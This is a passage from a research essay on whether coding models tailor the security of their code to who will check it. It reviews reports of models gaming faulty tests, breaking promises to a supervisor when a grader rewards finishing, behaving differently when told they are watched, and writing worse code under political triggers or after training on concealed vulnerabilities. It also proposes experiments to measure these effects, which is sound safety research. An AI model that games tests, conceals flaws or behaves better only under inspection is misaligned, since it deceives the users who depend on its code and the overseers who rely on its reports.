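Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, got the opposite result with coding agents. They reconstructed 70 situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability into a real, publicly available application, then had agents repeat each task three times for each version of the request. An agent running GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the flaw again in 25.7% of runs when the request was short and non-expert, and in 45.7% when it was detailed and professional.

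Judge prediction implies the reverse, since a professional is more likely to spot the flaw. But the professional requests contained technical instructions. Deng and colleagues read the agents' records and concluded that these instructions made the agents follow the specification more literally and left less room for their own judgement about security.

This may also be why the two experiments gave different results. In the Python tasks, the expert's request described what the program should do but never how. Precise requirements may help a model write secure code, while instructions about the method can commit it to an insecure design. Either way, the requests differed in much more than the skill of the person asking.

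Studies of real developers have a different problem, because the developers' own checking can also affect how secure the code is. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of developers using Google's Gemini, more experienced programmers produced somewhat more secure code (a correlation of 0.2). But experienced participants checked what Gemini wrote, which could account for the difference even if Gemini wrote the same code for everyone.

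Outside programming, the evidence is mixed on whether models give worse answers to people who seem less able to check them. A 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues appeared to show that they do for users described as "very uneducated". *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with other models. Accuracy fell by about 1% both for users described as very educated and for those described as very uneducated.

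*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found lower accuracy for less educated users in all three models tested, although GPT-4's decline on science questions was not statistically significant. An early version of Claude, one of the models tested, often gave these users condescending or mocking replies. A model seeking its readers' approval would be unlikely to mock them, so at least some of this behaviour looks more like imitation of how people treat those they consider uneducated.

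### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive clients

The best-known claim that flaws depend on who asks comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. It ran its own copy of the model, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

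The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. They changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a user's request. It normally described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. To this they added a type of client (such as a financial institution or a healthcare provider), a political detail (such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China), or both. None of these additions was relevant to the task.

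There were 121 such settings, including the one with nothing added. The researchers ran each task five times in each setting, which gives

$$121 \times 50 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

answers per model. Another language model then scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also scored, this judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

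With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, the Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, led to significantly less secure code.

CrowdStrike also describes two cases in detail. When asked to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly in the code, handled the customer's data insecurely and wrote invalid PHP, yet assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In the other case, the model built a working website for a Uyghur community with a sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found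 severe flaws every time. The flaws were milder when it asked for a football fan club's website.

The Uyghur website fits the definition of a hidden flaw well, because a user who clicked through it would see the expected pages. The PayPal code fits less well, because the user would soon notice that the PHP is invalid.

### Doubts about the result and a failed replication

CrowdStrike published the flaw rate for only one of the 120 settings that added something to the prompt. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company may have picked an especially bad case and that the unpublished rates were lower. This matters because a large number of comparisons will produce some big differences by luck. Each setting had 250 answers, so if we treat the answers as independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% is

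$$\frac{0.272-0.19}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.19\times 0.81}{250}+\dfrac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}}}\approx 2.2$$

standard errors. An increase this large has a chance of about 1.4% in any single comparison where the added words make no difference. Among 120 such comparisons, we should expect one or two.

The Tibetan figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. A consistent rise across many settings that mention Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong would be much stronger evidence, and CrowdStrike's statement about significance suggests that it found one. But nobody else can check how large or consistent the rise was without the other rates.

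In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh could not reproduce the effect. They tried several versions of the tasks and of the judging model's instructions, including a separate yes-or-no question about each task's flaw. They also made the political content much stronger. In one prompt, the model worked for an invented water-technology company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors.

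Their main difficulty was the baseline. With nothing political in the prompt, their judge rated 85% of DeepSeek-R1's answers as vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. A reader who doubted the judge's ratings checked some of the answers and concluded that the code was insecure. One task was almost the same as `find_user`.

When 85% of answers already contain flaws, there is little room for flaws to become more common. CrowdStrike's increase multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 1.6. The same change would raise 85% to only 90%, and detecting that reliably would take about 700 answers for each prompt. The failure to replicate is therefore poor evidence that CrowdStrike's effect does not exist. But it shows that the result depends on details that CrowdStrike did not publish, such as the exact tasks and the instructions to the judge. Kroiz and Singh say this too, and add that they have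 no background in security.

CrowdStrike varied who the client was without varying how well the client could check the code. The owner of a control system in Tibet is no worse at finding a flaw than an owner in Texas, so the effect would not support judge prediction even if someone confirmed it.

Some of the unpublished results could be more relevant, because the list of clients includes several cybersecurity companies, among them CrowdStrike itself. If judge prediction is right, the model should write safer code for them than for, say, a retail company. Such a difference would not be decisive, since a security company presumably also wants secure code more than most clients do, but equally flawed code for both would give judge prediction little support.

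The list also includes clients "run by the Islamic State". If flaws also became more common in code for these clients, the cause could be a general reluctance to help objectionable clients rather than Chinese politics. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for the Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer. Its reasoning included a note that helping might be against policy, followed by an instruction to focus on the technical side. A model trained to refuse such clients may write worse code when it does not fully refuse.

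### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code for certain groups. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have led the model to associate these groups with negative things, and that this association then affected its code. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task.

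In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security vulnerability, without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave people dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were like this, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

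They then trained another copy on the same insecure answers, but changed the users' requests to ask openly for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This copy showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour.

Since the code was the same in both cases, learning to write vulnerable code cannot by itself have caused the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour depended on whether the code went against the interests of the person who asked for it. A natural interpretation is that the first set of examples trained the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, and that this carried over to other conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which reuses the same insecure code, builds on the similar idea that openly eliciting a bad trait during training can keep the model from showing it afterwards.

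The experiment therefore shows that concealing a flaw can matter a great deal in training, but not that models conceal the flaws they ordinarily write. Every answer in the training set contained a vulnerability that the user had not asked for, whereas most insecure code on GitHub comes from programmers who made a mistake. The original GPT-4o wrote vulnerable programs for about two-thirds of the requests in *Broken by Default*, yet it gave none of the disturbing answers that Betley and colleagues were looking for. A model can evidently write many flaws without having the broader disposition that their training produced.

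Emergent misalignment is also only an analogy for what CrowdStrike observed. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found misbehaviour on other subjects, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that training on politics caused insecure code. This could happen, and in a further experiment Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. But if mentioning Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 hostile in general, the model should also give worse advice on subjects other than programming, and CrowdStrike does not report testing this.

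Deng and colleagues offer more direct evidence about concealment in ordinary work. Across all versions of their experiment, agents wrote the target flaw in 434 runs. In 90 of these (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, so an inability to recognise the danger cannot explain these cases. Concealment does not describe them well either, because the agent often added a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. In the other 344 runs, the records contain no sign that the agent noticed the problem.

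### Telling a model that someone will check

No published experiment seems to have told a coding model whether someone will review its code and then counted the security flaws. The closest one, in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), looked at a different kind of bad work. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the task description. No honest solution could pass, so the model could succeed only by adding a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then ran the same 60 tasks again with one sentence added to the system prompt.

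| What the added sentence said | Tasks on which the model gamed the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the whole session | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 of 60 |

All four reductions are statistically significant, and the model solved the honest versions of the tasks as often as before. These results are the best evidence so far that what a current coding model is told about being checked can change the quality of its work. The sentence about recording gives no information about what the developer wants, so a model that only followed instructions would have little reason to respond to it.

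The plain instruction worked at least as well as any of the warnings, so the model did not need to expect a review to behave better. The warnings may have worked partly by suggesting that the developer cared about honest work. The difference between one task and six is too small to show that an instruction is more effective than a warning.

Models also respond to being watched in ways unrelated to quality. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had GPT-5.2 agents debate whether AI is conscious. The agents' vocabulary became more varied over the debate when they were told that researchers were monitoring and evaluating them than when they were told that researchers were only the audience. A change in the code after a review notice would therefore support judge prediction only if it affected flaws that the announced reviewer could find.

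Deng and colleagues tested two prompt additions similar to a review notice. Asking the agent to review its own changes lowered the rate of reintroduced flaws only from 25.7% to 23.8%. Saying that the code should be ready for production, without mentioning security, lowered it to 11.0%. The second addition implies that real users will depend on the program, and perhaps that someone will inspect it first. But it also sets a higher standard, so it has the same ambiguity as a security reminder.

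Ghosh's result may not carry over to security flaws. Sonnet 5.5 needed no extra knowledge to respond to a warning, since it could just leave out the special case. To respond to the same warning by writing secure code, a model would have to identify the missing safeguard and add it without breaking the program.

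## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Ghosh added review notices to tasks with a faulty test and counted how often the model cheated. A similar experiment could add review notices to tasks that need safeguards and count the security flaws. It would distinguish the competing explanations only if they predicted different results, and several of them predict the same result for most changes a researcher could make.

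For each explanation, the table shows how the share of working programs with hidden flaws should change when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. It lists the two versions of approval-seeking separately. An asterisk marks a prediction that no other explanation shares.

| What changes | Judge prediction | Trained neglect | Imitation | Lack of ability | Security not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
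| A security review becomes more likely | fewer* | same | same | same | same |
| The request gains a security reminder | fewer | same or fewer | fewer | same or fewer | fewer |
| The insecure form is more common in public code | same | same | more | same or more | same |
| The safeguard is harder to write | more | more | same | more | same or more |
| Training starts to reward security | fewer | fewer | fewer | fewer | fewer |
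| Training continues to reward function alone | more | more | same | same or fewer | same |

Varying the chance of review is the only change that isolates a single explanation, because a later inspection doesn't alter the model's habits, gaps in its knowledge or the wording of the request. Researchers have most often tested reminders and security rewards, but these are the least informative changes because every explanation predicts or allows fewer flaws in response.

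Testing whether models write a flaw more often when it is more common in public code can separate imitation from approval-seeking. The exception is when the safeguard has no drawbacks, because a model seeking approval would then also follow habit. The test is less useful for separating imitation from lack of ability, because a model that has rarely seen the secure form may not have learned it.

Making the fix harder should lead to more flaws if the model lacks skill, but also if the model or its training has traded off the effort of adding a safeguard against the chance that someone notices it is missing. Varying the difficulty is therefore more useful in combination with another change than by itself.

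### Asking for secure code every time

A security reminder combines a wish, a hint and a sign that someone may check. To test the effect of checking alone, researchers could put the same reminder in every request and vary only what the model learns about a later review. As in the paired tasks of Sun and colleagues, the coding task itself would stay fixed. The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Choose tasks that leave room for improvement.** Each task needs functional tests, prepared attacks and a flaw that the model still writes about 40% of the time when the request asks for secure code. Short tasks like Al Mamun and Uddin's may be too easy for the best models. Sun and colleagues' insecure C and C++ projects are more promising, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in 32% of attempts there despite a reminder.

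2. **Measure how hard each safeguard is.** In separate runs, the researchers tell the model what the flaw is and how to prevent it. If the model then writes a working and secure program in nine attempts out of ten, the fix is easy for that model. If it succeeds in only three, the fix is hard.

3. **Measure how common the flaw is.** The researchers collect public code that does the same job and count how often it uses the insecure form. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) is a partial precedent. It traced one vulnerable way of handling file paths across GitHub, and found that popular chatbots could reproduce it even for users who asked for secure code.

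4. **Fill four groups of tasks.** The groups combine easy and hard fixes with common and rare flaws. The unchecked multiplication in *Broken by Default* is probably an easy fix for a common flaw, because a short check prevents it and most public C code lacks that check.

5. **Add visible bugs for comparison.** These are ordinary mistakes that a user would see at once, such as a list in the wrong order. They should match the security flaws in difficulty and in how common they are in public code.

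6. **Write the review notices.** In one version, the project's guide for contributors says that the security team attacks every change before release. In another, it says that the security team does not attack changes before release. Both sentences mention attacks, so both give the model much the same hint. A third version contains an irrelevant sentence of similar length, perhaps about where the team stores its meeting notes. *SecDrift* (2026) used a placebo in this way to test whether naming an industry changes the security of code, and found no significant effect.

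7. **Run the tasks and attack the programs.** The model attempts each task several times with each notice, always in a new session. The researchers then run the functional tests and the attacks.

Counting scanner warnings would be a poor substitute for attacking the programs. In *CodeAssay* (2026), prompting for security made programs longer but did not consistently raise or lower the number of warnings. Low-severity warnings from Bandit rose from 0 to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 24 to 15 for GPT-4o. The paper concludes that its two analysers could not show whether security had improved.

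The researchers should also report the share of all attempts that produced working, secure programs, because a notice, like BaxBench's reminders, might remove flaws mainly by breaking programs.

### What the results would mean

If warning the model that its code will be attacked reduces hidden flaws but not visible bugs, that favours judge prediction. The user would notice visible bugs anyway, so the warning adds little reason to avoid them. If the warning reduces both, it may simply have increased the model's overall effort.

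A model might instead write safer code after reading that nobody will attack it, because its own work is then the user's last protection. A conscientious engineer could react the same way. That would be evidence against judge prediction and would fit a model that serves the user's interests.

Judge prediction also implies that a small chance of review should be enough for easy safeguards, while harder ones need a larger chance, because a safeguard is worth adding only if $dL > c$. Researchers could test this with notices that the security team attacks no changes, one in ten, or all of them. Easy safeguards should start to appear at one in ten, and harder ones mainly when the team attacks every change. A model that only reacts to the word "attack" would not show this pattern.

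The effect can only appear if the model is able to write the safeguard, so hard fixes that it gets wrong even with exact instructions are weak evidence about its aims. If the notice has no effect on easy fixes either, that is stronger evidence against judge prediction.

The imitation and judge-prediction explanations could both be true. Common flaws might outnumber rare ones under every notice, and both kinds might become rarer when the model expects an attack. The model would then have a habit of imitation that it can override when it expects an inspection. An experiment that varied only the notice or only the type of flaw would miss one of the two causes.

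If the approval-seeking explanation is right, matching the visible bugs could be difficult, because training will have left few of them to count. Comparing odds instead of percentages helps. By that measure, a fall from 40% to 30% is as large as a fall from 10% to about 6.7%, because both multiply the odds of a flaw by about 0.64.

### How many programs the experiment needs

Suppose that the flaw rate is $p_1 = 0.40$ without a review and that the researchers want to detect a fall to $p_2 = 0.30$. They want an 80% chance of finding such a fall if it exists (the test's power), and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent programs in each condition is

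$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p = 0.35$ is the average of the two rates. This gives about 356 programs per condition. A reference table, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, lists almost the same number, 358. Only working programs count, so if 80% of attempts work, the model has to make about 445 attempts per condition.

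Several attempts at the same task are not independent, because some tasks invite the flaw nearly every time and others hardly ever do. If the model attempts each task $m$ times and the correlation between attempts at one task is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the required sample triples to about 1,070 programs per condition. Ignoring the correlation can greatly understate the uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the correct standard error on one popular reading test was about three times the naive one.

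That calculation assumes that each condition uses different tasks. If the model attempts the same tasks under both notices, the researchers can compare each task with itself, and most of the differences in difficulty cancel out. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks in such a paired design:

$$n_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

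Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\omega^2$ measures how much the effect of the notice varies from task to task, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the random variation between attempts at one task under each notice, and $K$ is the number of attempts per task and notice.

Take the same example, with half of the total variation coming from differences between tasks. If the tasks' flaw rates under the two notices correlate at 0.9, then 54 tasks with five attempts each are enough, or 270 programs per condition. If the correlation is only 0.5, the experiment needs 124 tasks, or 620 programs per condition. A small pilot could estimate the correlation before the full experiment.

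Comparing hidden flaws with visible bugs takes more data, because the researchers have to estimate the difference between two changes. If hidden flaws fall from 40% to 30% and visible bugs stay at 40%, the experiment needs about 730 independent programs in each of the four groups. Testing hard and easy fixes separately raises the total again.

With several models, notices and types of flaw, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the main comparison before they begin. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions.

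### How much a result should change the odds

How convincing a result is depends on how plausible judge prediction was beforehand. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the chance that a positive finding is true. Let $R$ be the odds before the experiment, $\alpha$ the chance of a false positive and $1-\beta$ the power. In terms of odds, his formula and its counterpart for a null result (no significant difference) are

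$$\text{after a positive result: } R \times \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{after a null result: } R \times \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that judge prediction starts with a 20% chance of being true of the model under test, which means odds of 1 to 4. A positive result multiplies the odds by $0.80/0.05 = 16$, which brings them to 4 to 1, or 80%. A null result multiplies them by $0.20/0.95 \approx 0.21$, which leaves about 5%. (The 5% false-positive rate covers chance differences in both directions. Since only a fall in flaws would support judge prediction, a fall should count for somewhat more than this.)

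A real experiment would be less decisive. The notice might make flaws rarer for another reason, such as suggesting that the user cares more about security. Ioannidis's bias term $u$ can represent this problem. It is the chance that a study reports an effect when it would otherwise have found nothing. The model might also ignore the notice or not believe it. The table shows how much these problems matter if judge prediction starts with a probability of 20%.

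| Assumption | Chance of judge prediction after a fall in flaws | After a null result |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment works as intended | 80% | 5% |
| 15% chance that something else causes a fall ($u = 0.15$) | 52% | 5% |
| 50% chance that the notice has no effect on what the model expects | 68% | 13% |
| Both problems | 40% | 13% |

If both problems are present, judge prediction would still be less likely than not, even after a clear fall in flaws. Testing more programs would help little, because neither problem comes from random variation. The visible bugs and the placebo sentence reduce the risk that something else caused the fall, and separate checks can show whether the model believed the notice.

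### Whether the model believes the notice

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided telling models in the prompt what a grader wanted. They thought a model might not believe such a statement, or might recognise it as a test and do what it assumed the evaluator wanted. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between what the grader and the user wanted as a test and sided with the user.

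A model's disbelief of a review notice may be less of a problem than one recent result suggests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, treated a false fact in its prompt as true only 9% of the time before training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, and 86% of the time afterward.

But the measure counted an answer as a failure if it named the prompt as the source of the fact, and the original model nearly always named the prompt when it went along with a fact. A coding model that mentions the security team and then adds a safeguard has still responded to the notice. Many of the false facts also contradicted what the model knew, whereas it is normal for a security team to attack new code.

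Suspicion of a test is harder to deal with. A model that suspects a test may expect someone to inspect its code whichever notice it reads, which would shrink the difference between the conditions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't mention the test, and that the direction of the change varies between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

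Several checks would make a null result more trustworthy:

- **Read the model's reasoning.** *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) has a judging model record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader, uses the grader as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. The same scheme would work for a security team. It can show that a model noticed the notice, but silence does not show that the model ignored it.
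- **Use the same notices on Ghosh's faulty tests.** If the model cheats less when it expects a review but writes just as many security flaws, disbelief is a poor explanation for the null result.
- **Test a model with known behaviour.** Researchers could train a copy to add safeguards only when someone will attack the code. If the experiment fails to detect this, its null results on other models mean little.
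- **Compare a condition with itself.** Kaplan recommends drawing two samples from the same model under the same conditions. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much of any other difference could be noise.

Kaplan's results are also a reason to run the experiment with the model's reasoning both on and off. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. The model's answers barely changed until that share reached 90%, although readings of its internal state had shifted steadily. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. A notice could affect a model's code in one setting but not in the other.

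### Changing beliefs through training

Højmark and colleagues' own method does not use a notice. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks, so a model that aimed only to satisfy users would use the style they preferred in both cases.

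The contrast is necessary because if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model might assume that users shared it and follow it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. On average, the later versions followed the grader more. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

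| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These results are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a coding model's behaviour depend on what it believes a judge rewards. They make judge prediction a more plausible explanation of security flaws too, but nobody has yet used the method to count vulnerabilities. The results come from a single training run and from versions of o3 that OpenAI had not given safety training.

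A security version could use two types of flaw. One copy of the model would learn that the grader attacks programs with SQL injection but never tests file paths, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both would learn that users want protection from both attacks. If judge prediction is the right explanation, each copy should write more of the flaw its grader doesn't test for. Greater knowledge of security would not explain this difference, because both copies would have read about both flaws.

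The documents would not have to look especially authentic. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that consistency between documents and clear repetition of the main claim mattered much more than realism. But a null result would again be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their method many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result with a new model might only mean that the training was poorly set up.

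### Comparing models trained with and without a security reward

Suppose all the checks succeed and the flaw rate is 40% under both notices. With 356 independent programs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about seven points either way, so a review might still lower the rate to about 33%. The result would rule out more case-by-case tailoring than that on these tasks. It would be consistent with trained neglect, which predicts the same flaw rate under both notices.

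To study trained neglect, researchers have to change the training. They could start several copies of one base model, before any reinforcement learning, and give them the same tasks and the same amount of training. Only the reward would differ. *SecureCodeRL* writes the reward for a program $y$ as

$$R(y) = \alpha\,R_{\text{func}}(y) + \beta\,R_{\text{sec}}(y),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the weights given to function and security. Some copies would train with $\beta = 0$, so that only functional tests counted. Others would train with a positive $\beta$ and a security score based on real attacks. The researchers would save each copy at regular intervals (the saved versions are called checkpoints) and count the flaws in its working programs.

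The copies trained on function alone are the most informative. If approval training causes neglect, flaws should become more common in these copies than in the base model, especially where a safeguard takes many lines of code or risks breaking a test. A penalty on long programs should make the increase larger. If the flaws come only from imitation, they should stay about as common as in the base model. The comparison should use tasks that the base model could already solve, because a copy that learns to solve harder tasks will also meet harder security problems.

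An increase in flaws could also mean that the model had lost its knowledge of security. To check this, the researchers could show every checkpoint the same mixture of flawed and secure programs and ask which are vulnerable. If a checkpoint recognises flaws as well as the base model did but writes more of them, neglect explains the increase better than lost knowledge does.

Wu and colleagues showed that training with a security reward is feasible, but they did not reward code for passing functional tests, because writing good tests for so many different requests would have taken too much work. AutoBaxBench, the collection of web tasks that Sun and colleagues adapted, includes both functional tests and attacks, so it could supply some of the training tasks.

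Each reward needs several training runs, because two models trained with the same reward may develop different habits by chance. Even ten thousand programs from one model are evidence about only one run. Repeating the training would be expensive with a leading model but manageable with small open models like those Wu and colleagues used.

The researchers could then give the trained copies the review notices. The copies trained on function alone may write more flaws than the base model. If the extra flaws disappear when the notice says the security team will attack the code, training has taught these copies to adjust their code to whoever will judge it. If the extra flaws remain under every notice, they are a fixed habit. The same test is useful for the copies trained on security. If they write secure code when told to expect an attack but write flaws again when told to expect none, the security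 reward has taught them to pass inspection.
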